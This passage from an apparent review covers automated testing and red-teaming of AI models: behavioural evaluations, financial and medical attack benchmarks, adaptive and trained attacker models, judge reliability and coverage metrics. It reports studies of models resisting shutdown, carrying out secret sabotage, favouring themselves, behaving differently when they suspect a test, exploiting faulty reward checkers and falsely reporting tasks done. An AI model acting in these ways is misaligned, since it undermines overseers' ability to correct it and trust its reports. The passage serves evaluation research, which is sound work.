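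2. Ideation: a model invents scenarios, each with a situation, a user, instructions for the model under test and any tools it may use.
3. Rollout: a model acts out each scenario. It plays the user and makes up the results of any tool calls, until the behaviour appears or the conversation reaches its maximum length.
4. Judgment: a model scores each conversation for the behaviour on a scale of 1 to 10, and another model writes a report on the whole set.

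The settings, description and examples form a configuration file called the seed, which also specifies which model does each job, how long the conversations may be and how varied the scenarios are. With a diversity setting of 0.2, a set of 50 tests contains ten different scenarios and four variations of each. Bloom writes new conversations on every run, so results are hard to interpret without the seed.

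Gupta and colleagues tested 16 models for four behaviours: encouraging a user's delusions, carrying out secret sabotage when instructed to, resisting shutdown, and favouring themselves when acting as a judge. They ran three sets of 100 conversations for each model and behaviour, 19,200 in total. Designing and generating all four test sets took a few days. The main result is the elicitation rate, the share of conversations that scored 7 or more. On delusions, it ranged from 0% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 88% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Rates could also differ widely between behaviours for the same model. Kimi K2 Thinking had a rate of 2% on delusions but between 42% and 74% on the other three.

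Bloom designs every scenario to bring the behaviour out, so these rates do not estimate how often a model misbehaves in ordinary use. Claude models scored lowest overall, in tests that another Claude model wrote and judged. Three of the newer Claude models and Grok 4 repeatedly remarked that they seemed to be in a test. In a separate study of self-favouring, models were less likely to favour themselves in conversations where they made such remarks, so the low scores may partly reflect models recognising the test.

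To check that Bloom detects real differences, Gupta and colleagues secretly instructed models to adopt ten odd habits and compared them with the same models without the instructions. Bloom distinguished the two versions for nine of the habits. The tenth was self-promotion, which the ordinary model showed just as often.

Bloom is less suitable for testing whether an answer is correct, such as whether a program works, because the judging model may not know. In subjective cases, the best judge's scores agreed fairly well with people's. Bloom also can't test what a model would do with real tools, because it invents the tools' results.

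### Seeds from bankers and clinicians

A general language model can write test cases for a behaviour such as flattery from a short description, because its training already covers that behaviour. Financial crime is harder because it has more varieties than an outsider could list, and many requests for help with it sound like ordinary professional questions. Dimino, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Risk-Adjusted Harm Scoring for Automated Red Teaming for LLMs in Financial Services*, therefore worked with financial experts to build a test set, FinRedTeamBench. Its taxonomy has seven risk areas and 34 subcategories, from insider trading to unfair lending. The experts wrote seed prompts, and a language model expanded them with templates drawn from regulations, supervisors' guidance and past misconduct cases. The test set has 989 prompts, with 28 to 31 for each subcategory.

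Three language models judge every response. Each one labels it a refusal, a safe alternative (a refusal with harmless general information) or a harmful disclosure, and a response counts as a failure if at least two judges call it harmful. Since a vague hint and a workable plan would count equally, Dimino and colleagues also calculate a risk-adjusted score:

score = 0.5·S − 0.5·H·w·(1 − 0.2·d) − 0.1·E

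Here S and H are the shares of judges who chose "safe alternative" and "harmful disclosure". The severity w is the average rating from the judges who chose "harmful disclosure", where low counts as 1/3, medium as 2/3 and high as 1. d is the share of judges who noticed a legal or ethical disclaimer, and E measures disagreement between the judges from 0 to 1. If all three judges see a disclosure of high severity and no disclaimer, the score is −0.5. If two judges see a disclosure of medium severity, the third sees a safe alternative, and one of the three notices a disclaimer, the score is 0.17 − 0.21 − 0.06 = −0.10. A unanimous refusal scores 0 and a unanimous safe alternative scores 0.5, so a model can raise its average score by explaining its refusals, even if it makes just as many harmful disclosures.

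The nine models in the study failed on 53.3% to 91.7% of the prompts at the most predictable output setting. The system prompt probably raised these rates, because it told the models to explain financial crime in detail and without moral judgement. A bank would be unlikely to give its own chatbot such instructions. The largest model had 72 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest current models.

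When a model withstood a prompt, an attacking model received the judges' feedback and tried again, for up to five rounds. The extra rounds changed how the models ranked. Nemotron-3-Nano had the lowest failure rate after one round, at 53.3%, but reached 95.9% after five. Qwen3-30B-A3B rose only from 59.4% to 80.1%.

The failures that took longer to find were probably milder, although Dimino and colleagues conclude that the longer conversations also produced more severe disclosures. Nemotron-3-Nano's average score fell from −0.211 to −0.266 while its failure rate rose by 42.6 percentage points. If both averages cover all the prompts, each added failure lowered the total score by about 0.13 on average, compared with about 0.40 for each failure in the first round.

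In medicine, experts have done even more of the writing. In *A Multi-Domain Red Teaming Framework for Safety, Robustness, and Fairness Evaluation* (Feier, Kocaman and colleagues, 2026), three clinicians prepared 1,500 scenarios in nine categories and more than 150 subdomains. Many scenarios included a deliberate complication, such as missing context, contradictory details or a change in the patient's demographic group. The researchers tested eleven models on a random sample of 690 scenarios. GPT-5 scored the roughly 7,600 responses, even though it was one of the models being tested. People then reviewed 760 of the responses, including all the high-risk ones.

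Average scores ranged from 0.791 to 0.984 out of 1, but these averages included some complete failures, and one missed emergency can matter more to a patient than a slightly better average. Claude Opus 4.1 averaged 0.973 but scored 0 on at least one scenario, while GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older model, averaged 0.887 and never scored below 0.53.

The scenarios average fewer than five per subdomain. A model that passes five out of five tests could still fail 45% of the time, by the calculation behind the Rule of Three. Passing all of the roughly 29 prompts in a financial subcategory would lower that figure to about 10%. A broad taxonomy helps testers find weak areas, but they need more cases in each area before they can call it safe.

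### Using the results of earlier tests

Like an equal allocation of trials, a fixed set of prompts wastes tests on areas where the model never fails. *CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, September 2026), a Microsoft Research project, lets each result influence the next test. One model, the Challenger, writes the tests. The model under test responds, and a third model, the Judge, scores the response. The system stores every result in a memory.

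The first 12 tests cover each of 12 risk categories once. After that, the system often chooses a category by Thompson sampling, as in the tests of the airline agent but without impact scores. By default, on every fourth test it instead looks for a seed case in a collection of existing cases. The full collection has 4,090 cases, mostly from published test sets and reports of real attacks.

The Challenger then receives the category, a strategy such as adding misleading context, any seed case, recent results, and short descriptions of the 12 latest tests and the five that exposed the highest risk. Its new test must differ from those tests in, for example, the user's role, the language or the format. Without this rule, the Challenger could keep rewording the first test that worked.

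In one run of 99 tests, the first 12 found no failures. The 13th found one, and the system then directed 58 of the remaining tests at the two weakest categories.

Zhang and colleagues compared the adaptive tests with the original seed cases, sent unchanged. Every model with available results failed more often on the adaptive tests. The difference was largest for agents with simulated tools, which almost never failed on the unchanged cases. But the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from learning. The adaptive system both rewrites cases and uses earlier results, so a Challenger that rewrote every case without memory might do nearly as well.

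Zhang and colleagues tried seven models as Challenger and the same seven as Judge, always with Kimi K2.6 as the model under test. Averaged over the Judges, GPT-5.5 produced failures in 57.8% of its tests as Challenger, compared with 12.7% to 25.8% for the other models. The choice of Challenger accounted for 73.9% of the variation in the results, and the choice of Judge for only 5.6%.

An adaptive test takes about three model calls, one for each role, and an unchanged case takes two. At the failure rates in this experiment, finding one apparent failure therefore took about 5 calls with GPT-5.5 as Challenger, 24 with the weakest Challenger and 68 with unchanged cases. The last figure is rough because it comes from only about 76 cases. All three figures count calls per apparent failure, and an apparent failure is not necessarily a useful test. In the agent tests, one category, the registration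 of malicious tools, had the most tests and the most failures. If many of those failures have the same cause, u is low and the real advantage is smaller.

### Training a model to write tests for new goals

CART changes the Challenger's input but not its parameters. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) at NVIDIA trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to write tests for any goal a tester can put into words. Earlier training of this kind usually relied on a classifier for offensive or dangerous text, which is of little use for detecting other problems, such as code that leaks data through a web address.

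For each goal, a much larger model writes specific examples of the failure, ways of disguising the request, and a guide for grading the responses. Combining the examples and disguises gave 36,220 training prompts. The small model is then trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a test that succeeds, 0 for one that fails, and −0.2 for output in the wrong format. The model under test stays fixed during this training, although other projects train both models at the same time.

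The success rate rose from 33.89% to 85% on the goals used in training, but only from 20.87% to 29.35% on goals the model had not seen. The two pairs of figures come from different oracles, a language model with the marking guides for the training goals and fixed programs for the new ones. The programs are harder to fool but can miss a failure that takes an unexpected form.

After training, a tester needs about 3.4 attempts per success on a new goal instead of 4.8, which is just under a third fewer. Training is therefore worthwhile only if the tester expects to run a great many attempts. One version, trained against an unmodified copy of Qwen3-8B, did better, with a 37.8% success rate on new goals. Success on some new goals peaked early in training and then fell while success on familiar goals was still rising, which suggests that the model was becoming too specialised.

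After training, the successful tests were on average slightly less diverse than the untrained model's. Rewarding diversity helped in some training runs but made others collapse. On some new goals, both the trained and the untrained model scored zero because the larger model had elaborated on the goal and changed it so much that the tests no longer addressed what the program was checking. A person who read a few of the elaborated descriptions would probably have noticed the mismatch.

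### How much expert time each method needs

Few of these studies report hours, but the kind of work they ask of people differs widely.

| Method | What people supply | Time reported | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheckList | Templates and word lists | 2 hours per person | About 13 tests with 200 cases each |
| AdaTest | Choice among suggestions | 8 minutes per task | About 5 times as many failures per minute as CheckList |
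| Bloom | Description, settings, a few examples | A few days for four behaviours | 1,200 conversations per model |
| FinRedTeamBench | Taxonomy and seed prompts | Not given | 989 prompts |
| Medical framework | All scenarios and a review of 10% of responses | Not given | 1,500 scenarios, 690 used |
| CART | Taxonomy and existing test cases | Not given | 1,000 to 3,200 tests per run |
| NVIDIA's trained model | One description per goal | Not given | Unlimited tests |

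If a clinician needs ten minutes per scenario, 1,500 scenarios take 250 hours. At the same speed, experts writing three seeds for each of 34 financial subcategories need 17 hours. The financial method still requires evidence that the other prompts are realistic, and some of the hours saved would be well spent checking a sample of them.

It is less clear whether the extra expertise finds failures that general test sets miss. Dimino and colleagues argue that models refuse openly harmful requests but answer financial ones that sound legal or professional. That is plausible, but they give no results for the same nine models on a general test set. The medical scores offer some indirect support. They averaged about 0.96 on recognising acute risks and medical errors, which general safety tests might also cover, but only 0.79 to 0.83 on billing, liability and accountability. In the scenarios on fair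 treatment, changing a patient's demographic details also increased errors by 10% to 20%. An ordinary set of medical exam questions would not reveal this, because it has no pairs of patients to compare.

### Failures that the generator is unlikely to think of

A language model tends to generate probable text, so it may test familiar situations repeatedly and never test unusual ones. If a situation appears in about one of every 10,000 generated test cases, half a million cases should include it about 50 times, but a set of 100 has a 99% chance of missing it.

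Perez and colleagues acknowledge this problem and recommend generating very large numbers of tests. They also advise testers to examine small groups of failures, because real users may often ask questions that the generator seldom writes. Generating that many tests is practical for single questions but not for long conversations with an agent, and it doesn't help with situations that the generator almost never writes about.

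A taxonomy deals with the problem more directly. If "double financing" is an entry, the generator has to write about it, even if it rarely would unprompted. The CheckList experiment supports this, since a simple list of abilities more than doubled the number of bugs people found. But a taxonomy also has gaps, and within each entry the generator still tends to write the most familiar version.

Seed cases from outside the model can supply less familiar versions if the system uses them. In one CART run, only four of the 41 tests drew on a seed case, and the Challenger made up the other 37 from the taxonomy, the strategies and its memory of earlier tests. A single example can have a strong effect. When Gupta and colleagues gave Bloom no examples of self-favouring, it produced a different kind of scenario from the one in an earlier Anthropic study, and adding one example made the behaviour appear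 more often.

Using several generators should also help, because models differ in what they are likely to write. Gupta and colleagues asked different models to write politically themed questions. GPT-5's questions were largely neutral, while Grok 4's leaned Democratic more than any other model's. The results also depended on which model acted out the scenarios. When GPT-5 did, one of the planted habits was barely visible, and the altered and ordinary models differed by only about 1 point out of 10. With the other models, the difference was about 6 points.

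People can also write too narrow a range of tests, sometimes narrower than a language model's. Ribeiro and Lundberg asked a bilingual speaker to look for gender mistakes in translations from English to Portuguese. Working alone, the speaker combined 15 subjects with 11 predicates, all about relatives and their jobs, and found 4 errors. With suggestions from AdaTest's language model, the same person found 32 errors, involving 30 subjects and 27 predicates.

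The objection is strongest for inputs that are rare in written text but common in a particular workplace, such as a hospital's own abbreviations or a bank's internal forms. Models trained on similar text will probably share these gaps, so adding more generators won't close them. None of these studies compared its tests with a record of failures real users had encountered. A developer with such a record could produce a test set without showing it to the generator, then count how many of the recorded failures the set would have caught.

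## Deciding whether a test has exposed a real failure

A generated test case usually comes without a correct answer. If a language model invents a patient with an unusual mix of symptoms, the tester can record the tested model's advice but still has to find out whether it is right. Software engineers call this the oracle problem, where an oracle is any method for judging whether an output is correct. An oracle that flags correct outputs as failures lowers v, the share of apparent failures that are real, and one that accepts incorrect outputs misses real failures.

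### Six kinds of oracle

After making a small change to an input, such as a picture of a five, the tester can often keep the original label. But the change may alter the correct answer, as it often did with the house numbers. The original label can also be wrong. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, reports errors in 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a widely used set of programming tasks.

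**Differential testing** gives the same input to several systems built for the same job and treats disagreement as a sign of error, as DeepXplore did with driving networks. If three credit models approve an application and a fourth refuses it, at least one is wrong, provided the application has a single correct answer. The disagreement doesn't show which one, and the method misses every error the models share. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) cites a study of more than 350 language models that agreed on wrong answers 60% of the time on some benchmarks.

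**Metamorphic testing** checks whether a required relation holds between a model's outputs for related inputs. For example, rewording a question should not change the answer. CheckList's invariance and directional tests work this way. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, applied 36 relations to three language models in about 561,000 tests, and the outputs broke the relation in 18% of them. The researchers checked 967 of these violations by hand, and 62% were real errors. The most common cause of false alarms was a faulty change to the input, such as an intended spelling mistake that turned "capital" into "apitpul".

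A model can also be consistently wrong. The original answer was incorrect but the relation still held in about 27% of the tests, while in about 10% the answer was incorrect and the relation broke. A single relation therefore exposed only about 10 in every 37 wrong answers, although a tester can apply several relations to the same answer.

An executable check uses a program to decide whether the model failed. The program can run generated code on inputs with known outputs, or look in an airline's database to see whether an agent cancelled the right booking. This is fast and repeatable, but the program checks only what someone thought to specify. A checker that compares text will reject "0.5" if the stored answer is "1/2". In one audit that Gupta and Joshi describe, 38.5% of 226,000 rejected answers were correct. Software tests more often make the opposite error and accept wrong code. For 28.5%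 of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, an automated attacker found a repair that passed the tests but was known to be wrong.

**People** can judge things that no program can, such as whether a reply to a bereaved customer is tactful, but they are slow and they disagree. In a data set that Kohli used, 100 people had judged whether one sentence follows from another, and at least 80 of them agreed on only 179 of 1,000 items. Researchers use this data set to study disagreement, so people would probably agree more often on ordinary items. A case that divides experts evenly may have no single correct answer, which makes it a poor test.

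A language model can judge whether a test has exposed a failure. It costs far less than a person and can assess almost any text, but irrelevant features can affect its verdict. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found that changing the style of replies could add 24 percentage points to the share of harmful ones that a safety judge missed. Judges may also accept answers too readily. In *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small language models as judges, 60% to 65% of the three best judges' errors were wrong answers that they accepted.

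### The arithmetic of rare failures

Suppose a model fails on 0.1% of inputs, and a judge catches 95% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of good outputs. Among 100,000 outputs there are 100 failures, and the judge flags 95 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 good outputs. Only 95 of the 1,094 flags, or about 9%, are real. In general,

precision = r·t / (r·t + (1 − r)·f)

where precision is the share of flags that are real, r is the failure rate, t is the share of failures that the judge catches (its recall), and f is the share of good outputs that it wrongly flags.

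The tester can send the 1,094 flagged outputs to a second judge with the same error rates. If the two judges' errors are independent, the second one confirms about 90 of the real failures and only 10 of the false alarms, so precision rises to 90%. Independence means the second judge is no more likely to flag a good output that the first one flagged than a good output that the first one passed. If the second judge repeats half of the first judge's false alarms, about 500 remain and precision is only 15%.

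| True failure rate | One judge | Second judge, independent errors | Second judge, repeats half of the false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9% | 90% | 15% |
| 1% | 49% | 99% | 65% |
| 20% | 96% | over 99.9% | 98% |

Precision is much higher in the bottom row, so a search that makes failures more common also makes judging easier. This assumes that f stays at 1%, but a search guided by the judge's own score will tend to raise f, because it keeps any output that the judge wrongly marks as a failure.

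*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in the monitoring at MagicSchool, a company whose AI tools serve millions of teachers. The company's judge models flagged 140,000 failures in 2.5 million evaluations, and a second model failed to confirm 94% of those flags. The team then chose the best judge model for each kind of failure and rewrote many of the instructions so that only clear failures counted. They also ran most judges up to three, four or five times on each case, and counted a case as a failure only if every run flagged it.

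On 2,482 artificial cases, the 21 judges originally raised 4,002 flags, 24 of which marked real failures. After the changes, they raised 88 flags, 43 of which marked real failures, so precision rose from 0.6% to 48.9%. The improvement may be smaller on new cases because the team tuned the judges on these same cases. The team also checked the two sets of flags by different methods. At least 30 of the 43 real failures were malformed or cut-off replies, many of which a simple program could probably have found.

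Requiring all five runs to agree can also hide failures. If each run independently caught 95% of failures, all five would catch only 77%. To check for missed failures, the team wrote 570 deliberately severe ones. The final judges caught them all, but this doesn't show how many milder failures they miss.

### Why a second judge adds less than it seems

Running one judge again removes only its random errors. A different model should help more, but Kohli found that models from different companies often make the same mistakes. The study compared nine judges from seven model families with the majority view of the 100 people, and estimated the number of independent votes as

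n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)·φ)

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With k = 9 and φ = 0.391, the panel had about 2.2 independent votes. Even an unlimited number of such judges would give no more than about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, but the correlation was just as high on a different task, choosing the better of two replies.

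*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found the same pattern with a cheaper type of judge. Of 84 wrong scores that this judge gave with high confidence, 73 matched the median score from three language models.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) provides the most direct evidence on second checks. One judge flagged replies to attacks as harmful, and people then labelled 6,642 of the flagged replies. Only 1,437 were harmful, a precision of 22%. Four other safety judges assessed a balanced sample of these replies and did little better than chance. When the other judges were all wrong about a reply, the remaining judge was right only 17% to 30% of the time.

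The paper concludes that safety judges do barely better than chance on attacked models, which is too strong as a general conclusion because the sample left out all the plain refusals that the first judge had correctly passed. The four judges tested are also fairly old. But the sample does match what a second judge sees, since a second judge receives only the responses that the first has flagged.

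The study also shows how a search can exploit a judge. An attack called Best-of-N tries up to 10,000 variations of a request and keeps the reply that a judge rates most harmful. On one small model it seemed the most successful attack, but it was the least successful after the researchers corrected for false alarms.

### How well judges agree with people

*ASEval* (Ma, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results for judging agents that can run commands and edit files. Its judge, Claude Opus 4.5, reads the full record of an agent's actions, because an agent may refuse a dangerous request in words and still carry it out. The judge may report a failure only if the record contains an action that demonstrates it. The researchers labelled 200 records without seeing the judge's verdicts. The judge caught 48 of the 50 real failures and wrongly flagged 5 of the other 150 records, for a recall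 of 96.0% and a precision of 90.6%.

A quarter of those records contained failures. If only 0.1% did, a judge with the same error rates would have a precision of about 3%. This difference in failure rate already matters for the safest agent in the study, which used GPT-5.4. On the simpler attacks, the judge flagged only about 2.2% of that agent's runs, which is less than the 3.3% of good runs it wrongly flagged on average. It must wrongly flag this agent's good runs less often, but the sample is too small to show how many of the flags are real.

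Judging from the record of actions doesn't always work. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested whether judges can tell when an agent wrongly reports that it has finished a task. On simulated customer-service tasks, no judge had more than a 65% chance of ranking a random false report as more suspicious than a random true one, even with the full task specification. Guessing would give 50%. ASEval's judge may have had an easier job because it looked for a forbidden action rather than a missing or incorrect one.

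Gupta and colleagues hand-labelled 40 conversations to compare the scores of 11 judge models with human scores for Bloom, the Anthropic tool that invents and scores whole conversations. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest rank correlation with the human scores, at 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.75. Agreement was best for very low and very high scores. The researchers had refined the judging instructions by studying these two models' mistakes, which probably improved the two models' results.

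A rank correlation measures whether the judge puts conversations in the right order, not whether its scores are right. A judge that scored every conversation two points too high would have a perfect correlation of 1, but it would raise every conversation that deserved a 5 or 6 to 7 or higher, which meets Bloom's threshold. Claude models gave nearly the same score each time they judged a conversation, while GPT-5's scores varied more. This consistency doesn't show that the Claude models' scores are right, because a judge can repeat the same mistake every time.

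If a tester knows a judge's error rates, they can correct the overall failure rate. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) estimates t and f from a small set of outputs that people have labelled. If the judge flags a share q of all outputs, the true failure rate is

r = (q − f) / (t − f)

In the worked example, q is 1.094%, which gives the correct rate of 0.1%. But if the tester estimates f as 0.9% instead of 1%, the result doubles to 0.2%, and an estimate of 1.1% gives a result below zero. Measuring f to within 0.1 percentage points would take about 40,000 labelled good outputs. The correction is therefore useful for common failures but not for rare ones, and it doesn't identify which flags are real.

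### Testing the tests against a pool of programs

For programming tasks, a tester can run many candidate programs and use the results to judge the tests. In *EvolveCoder*, Ruan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had eight language models each write eight programs per task. They ran all 64 on every test and recorded the passes and failures in a grid.

A language model then wrote new tests in two ways. In one, it received the two best programs and three that disagreed most with each other, and looked for cases that the existing tests had missed. In the other, it received five programs that had nearly the same results on the existing tests, and had to write tests that at least one program passed and at least one failed. After three rounds, the average number of tests per task rose from 10.8 to 35.0, and the share of programs that passed fell from 43.8% to 31.2%.

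The language model also writes the expected output for each test, so some tests are wrong. Ruan and colleagues remove any test that fewer than 10% of the 64 programs pass. They also limit how many tests they keep with the same set of passing programs, since those tests probably reveal the same bug.

The 10% rule can remove correct tests. Suppose a task requires a program to handle an empty list, and only four of the 64 programs do so. Only 6% of the programs would pass a correct test for this, so the rule would delete the test even though it exposes a bug in the other 60. Because language models share many errors, such cases may be fairly common. The rule can also keep a wrong test if seven programs make the same mistake as the model that wrote the test.

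*Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) notes that when a generated test rejects most of the programs previously labelled correct, either the test is wrong or the programs share a bug. One way to tell is to look at which programs pass. Suppose a test on the empty list was deleted because only four programs passed it. If those four also do best on the other tests, the deleted test is worth rechecking by hand.

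Wrong tests also lower the pass rate, so the lower rate doesn't prove that the tests improved. The better evidence is that a small model trained with the final tests averaged 49.0 on outside benchmarks, compared with 46.6 for one trained with the initial tests. Some wrong tests probably remain, and Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee that the tests are correct. *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (2026) describes a similar project, in which an automatic filter rejected about 30% of the generated tests, but about 10% of those it accepted were invalid. Even a much lower rate matters when a program has to pass every test. If 2% of tests are wrong at random, about half of all tasks with 35 tests contain at least one wrong test.

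### What a wrong oracle does to a training set

The judge in the worked example is right about 99% of all outputs, but 91% of the outputs it flags are good. A developer who trains a model to avoid everything the judge flagged would mostly train it to avoid good outputs. For example, a medical chatbot might learn to refuse ordinary questions about medication. The five failures the judge missed would be left out of the training set or, worse, included as examples of good behaviour.

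Training can tolerate some random scoring errors. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained a model by reinforcement learning, scoring several of its programs for each programming task. Each time a task came up, they decided at random whether to reverse all its scores. With a 20% chance of reversal, the scores are correct 80% of the time, so training still moves in the right direction on average. The model's final score stayed within one percentage point of normal at that rate and within about two points at 30%, although the uncertainty was larger than these differences.

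A real judge makes the same mistakes repeatedly. When Plesner and colleagues replaced the programming tests with a small language model as judge, the best score fell from 0.900 to 0.704, while a larger judge gave 0.871. The small judge also made more errors, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of repetition. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which the checker for a set of arithmetic tasks wrongly rewarded answers containing the word "python". The model learned to use the word, and its accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker.

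Repeated errors are less harmful if the model doesn't learn to exploit them. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) trained models on programming tests that always accepted certain wrong programs. The faulty tests inflated training scores by about 8 points but had almost no effect on new tasks.

Wrong labels are easier to learn when they match mistakes that the model already makes. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) used a model's own wrong answers as labels and found that the model learned them more easily than correct ones and soon stopped exploring alternatives. A tester who labels new cases by a majority vote of similar models risks producing labels of this kind, because when the vote is wrong, the model under test is likely to favour the same wrong answer.

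## Measuring how much of the behaviour space has been tested

A confirmed failure shows that a model gets one input wrong, but not how many other kinds of input remain untested. Testing them all soon becomes impractical. Suppose a tester describes each request to a chatbot by eight features, such as topic, tone and rate of spelling mistakes, and allows five values for each. That gives 5^8 = 390,625 combinations, and at five seconds per test, running each once would take nearly 23 days. A ninth feature would raise this to almost four months.

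Real applications can need more features than that. In *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications*, Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues (2026) used 13 features to describe requests to a car's navigation assistant, which gave 11.7 million combinations. They used 18 features for requests to an assistant that controls windows, lights and heating, which gave 1.87 billion. Testing every combination in the second set would take almost 300 years at five seconds each. One of their two-hour test runs tested about 900 requests, or 0.008% of the navigation combinations.

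A tester can shorten the list by covering every combination of values for each set of four features, instead of for all eight. Four features with five values each have 625 combinations, so this takes at least 625 tests, or about 52 minutes, and usually somewhat more. It exposes failures that always occur when up to four features take particular values, but it may miss a failure that depends on five. Many sentences also fit each combination, so even the full list would leave out most of what users might type.

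Testers divide the behaviour space into defined parts and measure coverage, the share of those parts that their tests have reached. They can base the division on the model's internal units or on visible properties of its inputs and failures.

### Coverage of a network's internal units

Software engineers have long recorded which lines of a program their tests execute, because a test can't reveal a bug in a line it never runs. Pei and colleagues applied the idea to neural networks in 2017 with neuron coverage, the share of a network's units, or neurons, whose output exceeds a threshold on at least one test. Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*, compare it with several refinements:

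- k-multisection coverage divides the range of each neuron's outputs on the training data into k equal sections and counts the sections that the tests reach.
- Boundary coverage counts outputs above or below that range.
- Top-k coverage counts the neurons that rank among the k most active in their layer on at least one test.
- MC/DC coverage, which comes from safety-critical software, compares pairs of tests to see whether a change in one neuron changes a neuron in the next layer while the others stay the same.

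Suppose a neuron's outputs ranged from 0 to 10 in training, and three tests produce outputs of 1.2, 1.7 and 8.4. With an activation threshold of 0, the neuron counts as fully covered. If the range is divided into ten equal sections, the tests reach only two of them, because 1.2 and 1.7 fall in the same section, so coverage is 20%. Boundary coverage is zero because no output falls outside the training range.

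The choice of measure also makes a large difference in practice. For one small network and the same 10,000 images of handwritten digits, Usman and colleagues found neuron coverage of 96% with a threshold of 0 and 67% with a threshold of 0.75. Coverage with 1,000 sections was 59%, and boundary coverage was 0.6%. A figure such as "90% coverage" therefore means little unless the measure and its settings are given.

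Simple neuron coverage also reaches its maximum too early. On the same network, a tenth of the images reached the same maximum neuron and top-k coverage as the whole set. On another digit network, with a threshold of 0, 800 images of a single digit gave 100% neuron coverage, the same as 800 images of all ten digits. A tester who stopped at full coverage might never have tested that network on the other nine digits. Most of the finer measures did rise as the researchers added digits.

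In another experiment, Usman and colleagues planted a hidden trigger in a network, so that a small white square in the corner of an image made the network classify any digit as a seven. When 10% of the test images contained the square, accuracy fell from 98.5% to 89.6%. Neuron coverage hardly changed at any threshold, but boundary and k-multisection coverage increased.

*Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity* (Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2021) examined whether test sets with higher coverage contain more faults. The researchers drew sets of 100 to 1,000 ordinary images for six pairings of dataset and network. Because many misclassified images fail for the same reason, they grouped similar errors into clusters and counted each cluster as one fault. Neuron coverage had a significant positive correlation with the number of faults in only 2 of the 30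 combinations of pairing and set size, when about one would be expected by chance. The best of the seven coverage measures, k-multisection coverage, had such a correlation in 5.

A measure that ignores the network under test did far better. Geometric diversity describes each image by the features that a separate, general-purpose image network extracts, and calculates

G = det(V · Vᵀ)

where each row of V holds the features of one image and det is the determinant. G is the squared volume of the shape that the rows span, so it grows as the images become less alike. Two images with features (1, 0) and (0, 1) give G = 1. If the second image is (0.8, 0.6), which is closer to the first, G falls to 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, and two identical images give zero.

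Geometric diversity correlated with the number of faults in all 30 combinations, though Aghababaeyan and colleagues expected only a moderate relationship because their fault counts are approximate. Testers can use it to choose varied images before running or labelling any of them, but the number of images can't exceed the number of features. Some of the correlation may come from the method, because the fault counts also relied on grouping images by their features. The researchers looked for such a confounding factor and concluded there was none.

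Coverage is an equally poor guide to robustness. In *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019) compared coverage with robustness in 100 image classifiers, 75 of which they had retrained on adversarial examples. They measured robustness with the CLEVER score, which estimates the smallest change to an input that makes a classifier err. The score's correlation with neuron coverage was between −0.16 and −0.29, so networks with higher coverage tended to be slightly less robust.

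That figure is weak evidence about the quality of test sets, because every network received the same standard test images and the differences in coverage came from the networks themselves. In a second, more relevant comparison, Dong and colleagues checked whether adding adversarial examples that raised coverage more also led to larger gains in robustness after retraining. It did not, and the only significant correlation, for top-k coverage, was negative.

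### The dispute over Neural Coverage

Thresholds and sections discard much of the information in a neuron's output. Neural Coverage, which Yuan and colleagues introduced in 2023, instead measures how widely the outputs vary. For each layer, it calculates the covariance of every pair of neurons, which shows how far their outputs vary together, and averages the absolute values. It then adds up the layers' averages. The tester has no settings to choose, and Neural Coverage outperformed the older measures in Yuan and colleagues' experiments.

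Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, argue that a measure based on the variance of neuron outputs is not a coverage measure, because adding tests can lower it. If two tests produce outputs of +10 and −10 from a neuron, the variance is 100. Adding two tests with outputs of +5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5, although the larger set includes both original tests.

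Yuan and colleagues had noticed this and proposed ignoring any test that fails to raise the score, but that makes the score depend on the order of the tests. If the outputs of +5 and −5 come first, the score rises to 25, and then to 62.5 after the other two tests. If +10 and −10 come first, the score reaches 100 and stays there, because the other two tests would lower it. When Kim and colleagues shuffled standard test sets 20 times, the lowest score was up to 10.42% below the highest for large photographs and up to 4.22% below it for small ones. They also found that the last layer contributed more than 89% of the total, so the measure hardly reflects the rest of the network.

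The score also has no upper limit, so a tester can't use it to decide when to stop. Yuan and colleagues had argued that coverage of a neural network isn't directly comparable to coverage of a program, and that developers should push the score as high as they can. Kim and colleagues accept that the score could still guide a test generator, and describe the original experiment on that use as properly designed. The two groups therefore disagree mainly about what a coverage measure is for. A signal that tends to rise when a search finds something new is enough to guide the search, but a developer deciding whether a test set is good enough needs a fixed total. The developer also should not rely on a difference between two test sets that reshuffling could produce.

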